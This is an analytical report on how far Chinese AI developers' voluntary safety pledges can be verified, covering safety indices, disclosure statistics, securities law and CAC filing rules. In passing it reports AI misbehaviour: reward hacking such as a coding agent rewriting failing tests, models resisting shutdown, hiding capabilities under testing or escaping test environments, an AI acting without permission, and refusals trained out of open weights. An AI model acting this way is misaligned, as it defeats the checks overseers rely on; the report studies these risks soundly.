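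DeepSeek added detail about safety and training data in response to peer reviewers' comments, so questions from people with some power over publication can get a company to disclose more. However, reviewers normally judge the paper itself and don't rerun its experiments.

DeepSeek's work on reward hacking is a different sort of evidence. Developers often train a model by rewarding it for high scores on tasks, and reward hacking is when the model finds a way to score well without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests its program was failing. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek said it avoided using a second neural network to score reasoning tasks, because models in large-scale training learn to exploit such scorers. Concordia AI's newsletter of 15 October 2026 covers how DeepSeek now mitigates reward hacking in agents.

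This research matters for safety because an agent that cheats its scorer may also get around other controls. But DeepSeek would have a reason to do it even without a pledge, since customers don't want a coding agent that deletes failing tests. The work is good evidence that DeepSeek's engineers take the problem seriously, but much weaker evidence that they do so because of a safety principle.

### How the other papers compare

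Zhipu's 2025 technical report on GLM-4.5 includes results on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories such as bias, physical health and privacy. The test is cheap to run, easy to repeat and useful for comparing models. But it only tests whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list. A model could score well and still explain how to break into a hospital's network if a user kept asking.

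Moonshot went further in its report on Kimi K2, also from 2025. It used Promptfoo, an automated tool for attacking language models, to compare K2 with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The attacks covered subjects from harassment to chemical and biological weapons, and included jailbreaks that adapt over several attempts. Moonshot had signed neither pledge. This is only one report, but it is a reason not to judge a company's openness by whether it signed.

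The three developers are hard to rank from these papers because each chose its own tests. The problem extends beyond China. In *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which covers 15 leading developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Concordia AI says that developers' self-assessments lack standardisation and independent verification. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that Z.ai and xAI had both shared more about their risk assessments than before. Across the industry, however, they still found that assessments covered a narrow range of risks and had weak validity, and that external reviews were far from independent.

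American companies publish fuller safety frameworks than Chinese ones, but the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Willingness to answer questions also varied within each country. *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) records that Zhipu, OpenAI and xAI returned the institute's survey for its July 2025 index, while DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did not.

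One Chinese developer outside the seven companies has published something close to a Seoul-style framework. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, released a framework with red lines and early warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and other dangers. According to Concordia AI, a companion report measured 18 models against these red lines and indicators. AI Frontiers calls this a significant step but judges Chinese risk evaluation less mature than American and British work.

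The laboratory's example weakens the argument that Chinese developers cannot publish red lines. A state-backed laboratory may have more political protection than a start-up, and less to lose commercially if its models do badly. But its framework is public, so Zhipu or MiniMax could adopt it or explain what they would change.

### Z.ai and the delay of GLM-5.3

Outsiders could see that Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026, but its claim that it used the time to strengthen the model's controls needs more evidence. Results from the same attacks run before and after the delay would show whether the model had improved. A list of the security partners with early access would let outsiders check the claim with them.

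Z.ai's motive is also less clear than its announcement suggests, because China's Commerce Ministry had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, cites a Reuters report for this, published at least four weeks before Z.ai's announcement.

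*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), published the day before the announcement, described a policy taking shape in Beijing under which companies could release basic capabilities freely, frontier capabilities would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. A short delay for safety work would be a sensible way for Z.ai to show officials that it could manage the risk itself.

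None of this shows that anyone told Z.ai to wait. A two-week pause before an open release is much milder than the options the ministry reportedly discussed, which suggests that the company had some freedom to choose. But the delay is weaker evidence of self-governance if Z.ai was trying to prevent a ban. Correspondence with the ministry, or internal papers showing who first proposed the delay, would help show why Z.ai waited, but neither is likely to become public soon.

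American companies also take regulators into account when making decisions. A decision can improve safety whatever the motive, and users of GLM-5.3 may not care why Z.ai took two more weeks. But knowing the motive helps predict what the company would do if officials turned their attention elsewhere.

### Moonshot's cyber limits and ByteDance's safety department

Concordia AI's newsletter of 29 October 2026 reports that Moonshot's Kimi "curbs cyber offense". Limits on helping hackers would matter well beyond Moonshot's own customers, because Kimi K3 is among the most capable models that anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranked third on the Vals Index, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

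The value of such a curb depends on where Moonshot applies it. On its own service, the company can screen requests, close accounts and quickly change the rules. In the downloadable weights, it can only train the model to refuse, and other people can train the refusals away, as Anthropic's testers reportedly did to a large extent with GLM-5.3. K3's size offers some protection. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, the model would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. This would stop most hobbyists, but not a criminal group that could rent servers.

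To judge the restriction, an outsider would want refusal rates for the same set of hacking requests before and after the change, measured separately on the service and on the weights. Knowing how often the model refuses legitimate security requests would also help, since defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

Concordia AI reported in its newsletter of 15 October 2026 that ByteDance had created a new safety department. The department might be a late attempt to provide the specialist team that the Chinese pledge calls for, or it might regroup people who were already doing the work. Its remit could also be wider than the pledge's, which only ByteDance's cloud arm signed.

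According to CAICT's report, AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department, although the work also involves research, IT and legal staff. A small department therefore struggles to influence a large corporate group (小部门难以撬动大集团), so a safety department's place on an organisation chart doesn't show that it has much influence. CAICT acknowledges this problem even though it promotes the industry's pledges. The same point would apply equally to Google or Meta.

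The useful facts about ByteDance's department would be its headcount, whom its head reports to, and whether it can stop a launch that the product team wants. A large department could still be overruled every time if its head reports to the executive in charge of growth. A written veto is little proof of authority until someone has used it or records show that product teams changed their plans because they expected it.

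### What the Hong Kong listings add

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Unlike a voluntary pledge, a listing gives a company a legal reason to be careful about what it claims. Under Hong Kong's companies legislation, investors who lose money because of an untrue statement in a prospectus can claim compensation from the directors and others responsible for it. Those who authorised the prospectus can also go to prison for up to three years, unless they had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. Under the Securities and Futures Ordinance, which also covers later announcements, knowingly or recklessly publishing false information that is likely to move the share price can lead to ten years in prison.

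If MiniMax told investors that it red-teams every model before release, and its managers knew this was false, they would be taking a much larger risk than if the company made the same claim on AIIA's website. A precise safety statement in a filing therefore deserves more trust than one on the website, even if nobody outside the company has checked it.

But these laws protect investors, and a false claim about safety tests may not matter to them. Someone seeking compensation has to show a loss, and if MiniMax had skipped a test and nothing went wrong, its share price might never fall. A prosecutor could also do almost nothing with a vague statement such as "we attach great importance to AI safety", though they could use a specific one such as "we test every release for cyberattack capabilities".

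Prospectuses also contain long lists of risk factors. A company that warns investors that its models might produce harmful content is protecting itself from lawsuits, so the warning is little evidence of how hard the company works to prevent the harm. Hong Kong's annual environmental and social reporting rules cover product responsibility, including recalls, complaints, quality assurance and data protection. But they were clearly written with physical goods and consumer services in mind, and they don't require tests of dangerous capabilities.

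American securities law creates similar incentives for Meta and for Google's parent, Alphabet. In both places, leaving out a specific safety claim usually carries less legal risk than making one that might turn out to be false. A listed developer with cautious lawyers may therefore publish less about its safety work than its engineers would be happy to share.

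## What can be inferred from low scores and from silence

Chinese developers usually do badly when outsiders grade AI companies on safety. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- and DeepSeek got an F. A low grade can mean that the graders found something bad or that they found no information, and missing information accounts for much of these three companies' grades.

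### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, which are grouped into six domains. Each indicator is a narrow topic, such as bug bounties or watermarking. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model documentation, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey. They put everything into grading sheets with a column for each company.

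Seven outside experts graded the companies from these sheets. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade for a whole domain, rather than scoring each indicator, and decides how much weight each indicator deserves. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

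| | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 2.66 (C+) | 0.88 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | 0.65 (F) | 0.47 (F) | 0.33 (F) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | D- | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | D | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F | F |
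| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D | D- | D- |
| Answered the survey | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to mean anything. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade from C- to C, its overall score would rise by about 0.01, which is the size of the gap.

Reviewers also disagreed in ways the letter grades don't show. DeepSeek's two D-minuses could contribute at most about 0.33 to its overall score of 0.47, so at least one reviewer must have graded it above an F in a domain where its average was still an F. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell which reviewer did this or why.

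### What the low grades rest on

All three Chinese companies received failing grades for risk assessment. One of its indicators is whether a company tests its model for dangerous capabilities before release, including help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, deception and manipulation. For DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, every row of the grading sheet is marked "Not Mentioned."

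Z.ai's column has slightly more, but no details of any biological or chemical tests. The technical report on its GLM-5 model includes a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds vulnerabilities in real open-source software. The institute noted the score but did not count it as risk assessment, presumably because Z.ai reported it as an achievement. The score could have served as a warning if Z.ai had set a threshold in advance.

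The Future of Life Institute defines this domain by what companies do, but takes its evidence from what they publish. It acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor implementation. DeepSeek's F therefore shows that the institute found no published account of such tests on V4. DeepSeek may not have run any, or may have run them without publishing the results.

Companies outside China have blank cells too. OpenAI's column, for example, has "Not Mentioned" for manipulation. A blank cell may also reflect the testing of one model rather than a company's usual practice. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the AI, on the flagship model under review. But Anthropic had run such trials on its previous model, Opus 4.6, and an outside laboratory had run one that included an earlier Gemini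 model.

Something similar may have happened to Alibaba. Its risk assessment cell for scheming and misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, is blank. Yet the institute praises Alibaba for disclosing its models' tendency towards misalignment more openly than its peers. Reviewers also thought the company had dealt properly with an incident in which an Alibaba AI system acted without permission. That disclosure counted towards current harms rather than risk assessment.

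Whistleblowing policies are assessed under governance, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had published one. The institute says the assessment of the lowest-scoring companies "turned largely on absence of evidence", and the reviewers disagreed about how to treat that absence. Some saw little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at those companies.

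Alibaba got a D- for governance even though reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation there against someone who had reported a sexual assault. Z.ai, with no such case, got an F. The grades therefore don't rank the two companies by how they are known to have treated whistleblowers. The difference might come from company structure, which the governance grade also covers.

The institute's advice to Alibaba describes it as lacking a whistleblowing channel "even absent reported incidents", which contradicts the retaliation case in the same document. The institute gave Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word. Some of the advice may well be right for all three, but the repetition suggests that the institute had little information specific to each company.

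Current harms is different because several of its indicators use safety benchmarks that outsiders can run on a released model. These scores are evidence about the model itself, whatever the company publishes. DeepSeek did much worse on them than most companies, while Alibaba did better than the reviewers expected.

Even so, it is not direct evidence about the company's testing. DeepSeek could have red-teamed V4 thoroughly, seen poor results and released it anyway, or it could have done no red-teaming. Both would be worrying, but only the second would break its pledge to test before release.

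Silence is almost conclusive evidence on safety frameworks, because the institute grades published documents and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have published none. Z.ai had promised to publish one, but DeepSeek and Alibaba never had, so their low grades reflect a missing document rather than a broken commitment. Z.ai and Alibaba scored slightly higher than DeepSeek because the reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

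### Scoring disclosure instead

One way to avoid confusing secrecy with bad practice is to score only what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) does this for 13 companies, using 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover how people use it. A company could earn the point for disclosing its risk evaluation even if the published safety results were terrible, but not if it ran excellent tests in secret.

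The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image generator Midjourney got 14 each. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged 30. Zhipu did not reply to Wan and colleagues, and they did not score it. Baidu and 01.ai declined to take part, but so did Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia.

DeepSeek scored well above xAI here but below it in the AI Safety Index. It was also in the same middle group as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whereas the AI Safety Index puts Anthropic more than two grade points ahead of it. The difference makes sense because a company can earn points here for publishing its water use or its policy on storing user data, which have little to do with whether it tests for weapons risks. The scores are also dated, since they cover DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, the companies' flagships in May 2025.

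The researchers also found that disclosures are easy to miss. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not submit reports, so the team searched public documents itself, with a Chinese-speaking member checking the Chinese ones. It also had an AI agent search the same kinds of source. For 16 of Alibaba's 100 indicators, the agent found relevant information that the humans had missed, and for another 16 it missed information they had found. Either search alone would have made Alibaba look more secretive than it was.

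A newer count by SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looks at safety tests for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the firm could match a published safety result to the specific model in only 31 cases. Nine models had such a result by launch. For 813, it found no safety disclosure of any kind.

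SemiAnalysis's counting method lowers the share. As the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026) explains, the firm did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published tests only for the largest, the other seven would count as having no result. The total also includes 116 research models. But the firm accepted a fairly wide range of evidence, including findings on privacy, refusals and jailbreaks, and excluded only general statements that a company trains or tests for safety. It warned readers not to rank the companies by these percentages or treat a missing result as proof that nobody ran a test.

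### How much silence should lower an estimate

How much a reader can infer from silence depends mainly on how often companies that run a test publish the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a company tests whether its models help with chemical weapons. Assume also that companies that don't run the test publish nothing about it.

Now imagine 1,000 such companies, of which 500 run the test. If 90% of those publish, 450 companies publish and 550 are silent. Only 50 of the silent companies ran the test, so the chance that a given silent company ran it is 50 in 550, or about 9%. If only 30% of the testers publish, 850 companies are silent, and 350 of them ran the test. The chance is then about 41%, not far below the initial 50%.

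In general, if *p* is the starting probability and *q* is the share of testers that publish, the chance that a silent company ran the test is *p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*). The starting probability matters a lot too:

| Starting estimate that the company tests | After silence, if 90% of testers publish | After silence, if 30% of testers publish |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 15% |
| 50% | 9% | 41% |
| 80% | 29% | 74% |

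The SemiAnalysis count suggests that, for Chinese developers, the true publishing rate may be lower than either column. If the companies tested half of the 857 models, they published matched results for about 7% of those they tested, and a model without a result had about a 48% chance of having been tested. Because almost every release lacks a result, we can infer almost nothing about a particular release from its absence. The publishing rate is probably higher for flagship models than for minor variants, so silence about DeepSeek's V4 should be somewhat more informative.

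This complicates comparisons between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI publish long system cards with their major models, so if one of them left out a test that it normally reports, a reader would naturally guess that it had not run the test. The same omission by DeepSeek would tell a reader much less, because DeepSeek publishes less. Secrecy therefore gives a company some protection from this kind of inference, which is a good reason not to trust the company more, but doesn't make its silence stronger evidence.

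Several blanks in a row are also weaker evidence when they could share a cause. DeepSeek has five empty cells for dangerous-capability tests, but a single decision not to publish such tests would explain all of them, so the blanks after the first two or three add little reason for suspicion.

Failing to answer a survey is also ambiguous. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all skipped the July 2025 survey but answered the 2026 one. It would have been a mistake to conclude in 2025 that they had nothing to report.

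### Taking apart the argument from silence

The conclusion that a company with no published tests has no safety practice needs four claims:

1. Outsiders looked for a test result and found none.
2. If the company had published one, they would have found it.
3. If the company had run the test, it would have published the result.
4. A company that did not run this test has no safety practice worth the name.

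The first claim is true for DeepSeek's V4 and dangerous-capability tests, at least up to 3 June 2026. The second is reasonable but less certain than it sounds, as the two searches for Alibaba's disclosures showed. A result might be in a Chinese-language appendix, in a conference talk or on the page for a different version of the model.

Most of the trouble is in the third claim. A company might keep a result private because it was bad, because it would help attackers, or because competitors could learn from it. It might also share results with an official body that doesn't publish them by company. In July 2025, CAICT evaluated 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT's tests of Chinese models have identified high risks, but that most of the published results are anonymous. Someone had therefore tested these models, and the public still couldn't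 tell which company had which problem. (These were CAICT's tests, so they don't show that DeepSeek ran its own.)

The third claim has some merit, though. AI companies publish many benchmark scores whenever they release a model, and a good safety score would help promote it. Adding another table to a technical report takes little work. When a company reports its model's mathematics and coding scores to a decimal place but leaves out safety, it is fair to suspect that it either didn't run the tests or didn't like the results. Its silence is therefore more informative than that of a company that published no scores, although it doesn't show which explanation is right.

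The fourth claim goes too far. A company could skip weapons tests and still have people working on jailbreaks, privacy or harmful advice. According to Arab48, a public DeepSeek document describes safety evaluations, adversarial tests and internal systems for managing risk. Outsiders can't confirm this from the document, which gives no results for any specific model. Still, DeepSeek does claim to do safety work, even though it is silent on weapons tests.

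So the argument is a modest reason to lower one's estimate, but it isn't a proof, mostly because of the third claim. How far to lower the estimate depends on the company's publishing record and on the particular test.

### Whether the index is fair to Chinese companies

A common objection to the AI Safety Index is that it rewards habits more established in American companies, such as publishing voluntary policies and answering questions from non-profits. The Future of Life Institute tries to account for this by giving its reviewers background on Chinese law for each domain. It also suggests that Chinese companies may make few voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things and the companies deal with them differently.

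The choice of indicators gives the objection some support. Three of the ten information-sharing indicators are reporting under a G7 process, signing an EU code of practice and keeping to the Seoul Commitments. China is not in the G7, and the AI Safety Commitments that most large Chinese developers signed have no indicator of their own. This puts Chinese companies at a real but limited disadvantage. With an A for information sharing instead of a D-, DeepSeek would have scored about 1.0 overall, still far below Anthropic's 2.66.

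The objection is weaker for risk assessment. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon is not an American custom, though answering a think tank's survey might be. The institute also found no binding national rule that explicitly covers such risks when it summarized Chinese law, so legal compliance would not substitute for this testing.

Some explanations for low scores also imply that companies may be testing less, rather than testing and not reporting the results. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes Chinese frontier developers as generally treating safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. In those conversations, several people argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese companies with less of it for testing. If they are right, the companies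 have a sympathetic reason for testing less. A reader who accepts this explanation should start below 50% when estimating whether a company has run tests that need a lot of computing power and that no regulator requires.

Chinese companies are not the only ones to object. Mistral, the French developer that came last, told the news agency AFP that the institute's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral develops open models, as do the three Chinese companies in the index. Its objection may have some merit for indicators that assume a company controls how people use its model. But it is wrong for testing before release, which matters more when the weights are open. Wan and colleagues found that developers of open models tend to disclose more than others, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta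 did not.

The best reply to the fairness objection is that a company asking for trust should have to provide evidence. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to build a service on a DeepSeek model and wants to be 90% sure that the developer tested for dangerous medical advice. If it starts at 50% and finds nothing published, its confidence falls below 50%. Whether it falls to 41% or 9% doesn't affect the decision, because both are well short of 90%. The hospital can reject the model without believing that DeepSeek skipped the test or judging what is normal in Chinese companies. It should also reject a model from xAI or Mistral if the evidence is equally weak.

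Accusing a company of breaking its word requires more than a low score or silence. To report that DeepSeek had broken its pledge to red-team V4, a journalist would need evidence that it released the model without red-teaming it, such as an internal schedule or an account from someone who worked on the launch. "Not Mentioned" in a grading sheet would be a good reason to look for that evidence.

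## Why state regulation does not settle the question

Chinese AI companies' voluntary safety pledges still matter even though the government checks models. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to assess the model and file the paperwork with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), so a developer that publishes nothing about its safety tests may still have shown results to the government. But the official checks are mostly about the content a chatbot produces, especially political content, and they don't apply to a model that a company only posts for download.

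### Law, pressure and choice

A company may run a safety test because the law requires it, because officials have hinted that they want it, or because its own managers think it worthwhile. Only the last is self-governance, but the test looks the same to outsiders in all three cases.

One way to tell whether a company is following its own principles or obeying the state is to ask whether it would keep running a safety test without the rule or pressure to do so. If Tencent would drop a test once the CAC stopped requiring it, Tencent is obeying an order. Users may be just as safe while the order lasts, but the test is then a poor guide to how Tencent handles risks that the CAC ignores.

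Governments seldom withdraw safety rules, so there are few chances to see whether companies would keep following them without being required to. Even when a rule is withdrawn, companies may keep complying because they have already paid for the staff and software, or because they expect the rule to return.

Informal pressure is even harder to assess, because outsiders may not know that it exists. At the 2026 World AI Conference, leaders of Chinese labs said the government was not pressing them to stop releasing weights, according to Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to Asia Society's account. That is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Ministry's reported talks about restricting foreign access. Graylin thinks the labs may not have been told, officials may have disagreed, or the planned restriction may have been narrow.

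A partial substitute is to look at conduct that no rule covers. Moonshot's weapons-related tests of Kimi K2 are fairly good evidence that it acted by choice, since the company had signed neither pledge, though foreign customers may have wanted the tests. Testing before a rule requires it is weaker evidence, because a company that expects the rule has a reason to start early.

The same problem arises with American companies. California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so a framework OpenAI publishes now is weaker evidence of self-governance than the one it published in 2023.

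### A pledge that followed an investigation

On 4 December 2025, eight Chinese platform companies signed a pledge on the responsible use of AI with Beijing's consumer association. They included JD.com, Meituan, Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. MLex's *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps* (2025) reports that before the pledge, the association had spent three months investigating the use of AI on such platforms. It had raised concerns about undisclosed AI-generated presenters, misleading marketing and weak oversight.

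The companies' six-point pledge includes promises to ban deepfake impersonations of celebrities, label AI-generated content clearly, combine automated detection with human review, and penalise users who tamper with labels. Chinese law had required labels since September 2025, so the labelling promise was partly a promise to obey the law. The human review may go further than the law, but the companies offered it only after investigators had found problems.

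The pledge still has some value because it is easier to check than the AI Safety Commitments. Anyone can search Douyin for a fake celebrity selling face cream, and the association could repeat its investigation a year later and count the undisclosed presenters it finds. But this kind of pressure works best on harms that an investigator can see by using the product, and a consumer association is unlikely to discover that a model can help a chemist make a nerve agent.

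### What a developer submits before launch

The main Chinese rules on chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing from anyone whose public service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers almost any general chatbot.

The company first carries out a security assessment or pays someone else to do it. The assessment covers the training data, the rules the company's workers used to label the data, and the model's answers. Since 1 November 2025, a national standard has set out how to do this. The standard is formally only recommended, but China Media Project points out that a model has to meet the CAC's standards before a company can legally launch it in China.

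To test the model's answers, the company must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 types of risk. The bank must cover every language and every kind of output the service offers, such as text or images, and the company must update it at least once a month. The company checks whether the model's answers are acceptable.

The company then sends its file to the local branch of the CAC, which passes it to the national office. The file normally contains an application form, the assessment report, the user agreement, the labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. Filing works much more like applying for a licence than notifying a regulator, because the service can't lawfully open to the public until the CAC accepts the file.

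| Part of the process | What outsiders can see | What only the company and officials see |
|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | The national standard | The report and any problems it describes |
| Test questions | The minimum number and the 31 types of risk | The company's own questions, the answers and the scores |
| Filing | Official lists of accepted services | Rejected files, and changes officials asked for |
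| Incidents after launch | Whatever the company or the press reveals | Reports to the regulator |

The official lists give the name of the service, the company and the date. An outsider can use them to confirm that a company has filed a chatbot, but not to find out how well the model did in testing or whether it failed at first. An entry also usually names a service rather than each version of the model behind it, so it doesn't show what the company tested before its latest upgrade.

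The last row comes from a guide to AI emergencies that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released in September 2025. It sorts incidents into four levels of severity and tells companies to notify regulators of significant ones. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the guide briefly covers cyberattacks that use AI, but no other dangerous misuse and no loss of control.

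The 2,000 questions are a form of red-teaming, so a company that signed the AI Safety Commitments and ran only those questions could say it had kept its promise to test. The pledge would then have added nothing, and nobody outside the company could tell. Ten of the 17 original signatories also had input into the standard, so when they signed, many of them knew what the law would soon require.

### What "safety" means in these tests

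The standard first lists violations of "core socialist values" (社会主义核心价值观). These include undermining national unity and social stability, promoting terrorism and extremism, and endangering national security. Some of the other risks on the list would be familiar to a foreign tester.

A set of sample questions, partly written by an important body in the drafting process, shows how broadly companies might read the political headings. In the samples, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art counts as a possible form of extremism. Officials may not apply the standard exactly as it is applied in the samples, but a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to be cautious.

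China Media Project also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's R1 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 named no programmes and praised the government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. A handful of questions to three models can't show how often such answers occur. But R1's answer came through an American company that gives access to many models, not through DeepSeek's own service, which suggests that at least some of the restriction was in the model itself rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

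A chatbot that avoids every forbidden subject could well pass the Chinese tests even if it gives a trained chemist real help with a nerve agent when the request looks like ordinary laboratory work. A chatbot that refuses to help the chemist but is willing to discuss democracy in Taiwan would probably fail.

The rules do catch some dangerous answers. A direct request for bomb-making instructions probably falls under terrorism, and the emergency guide lists sharing hacking techniques as an example of harmful content. But the Future of Life Institute found that no binding national rule explicitly covers dangerous capabilities. A company that passes has shown that its chatbot meets officials' standards for the Chinese market, but a hospital in Brazil can learn very little from that about whether the chatbot would help someone with weapons or hacking.

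### Models that nobody has to file

For most of the seven developers, the biggest regulatory gap may be open-weight releases. In 2025, a group of Chinese legal and industry experts wrote in *Science* that China's AI rules focus on companies that provide services but exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. The group included the lead drafters of two proposals for a national AI law and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

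DeepSeek has to file a chatbot if it runs one in China, but this duty doesn't apply if it only posts the weights of a new model and offers no service. In practice DeepSeek usually does both, and the version it posts may have gone through many of the same tests. But the legally required checks apply to the service, including any filters around the model.

The experts mentioned "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models, suggested more caution with the most advanced ones, and urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about their safety measures. A DeepSeek employee put his name to these statements. In October 2026, China was introducing new export controls on AI, which the newsletter *AI Safety in China* described in a headline as "not the end of open weight".

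### The movement towards frontier risks

Official thinking has changed a good deal since the CAC wrote its rules for chatbots. The clearest record is a series of frameworks that TC260 has published each September since 2024, under the CAC's guidance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) already mentioned nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, in the same list as ideological security. It treated loss of control as a future problem and classed it under ethics. Version 2.0 reflected growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

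TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026 (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). It lists several loss-of-control problems, previously treated as future risks, among the flaws of current models. It describes reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their capabilities when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It warns that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable, which is a problem for any regulator that relies on test scores.

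TC260 also acknowledges that outsiders struggle to audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, because the developer designs them alone and the rules are opaque. It adds that developers of open models can't send a repair to every copy. The Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, published by OhmyNews, reports that version 3.0 still lists threats to the state's ideological security alongside the catastrophic risks that worry American lawmakers.

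The framework is guidance, so companies can't break it the way they can break a law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that regulators can still use it as a ruler to measure companies against, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A company that follows the advice may therefore be acting on principle or may just be responding to informal pressure from regulators. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* similarly argues that the CAC has been in no hurry to write more binding rules and keeps its influence through these yearly updates.

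In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at a technical centre of the CAC, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' guardrails. The article also quotes a researcher who described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The third-party checks and spot checks could amount to verification, at least for the officials who see the results.

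Firmer rules may follow. In May 2026, the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy naming "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But in May, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* included the view that the government had raised frontier safety for discussion without settling its position on it.

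### CAICT as promoter, secretary and examiner

The industry ministry's think tank, CAICT, has moved in the same direction. On 10 February 2026 it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, a much broader version of tests it started in 2024. The earlier version covered harmful content, resistance to attacks, and applications. Concordia AI reports that the new one adds "frontier safety", which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance.

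CAICT has listed its planned tests but has been slower to carry out the broad ones. Its first benchmark in 2024 included questions about power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but the results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination (made-up answers), as ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* points out. CAICT also tested coding models that year. In the first results of 2026, agents that run on personal devices seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new benchmark, and it is unclear when the rest will follow.

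CAICT has an odd position for an examiner. It promotes the AI Safety Commitments as AIIA's secretariat, and it also tests companies' models and issues certificates. One of its experts, Wei Kai, is a vice-chair of the AI safety group that TC260 set up in March 2026, so CAICT also helps write the standards. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen, runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models.

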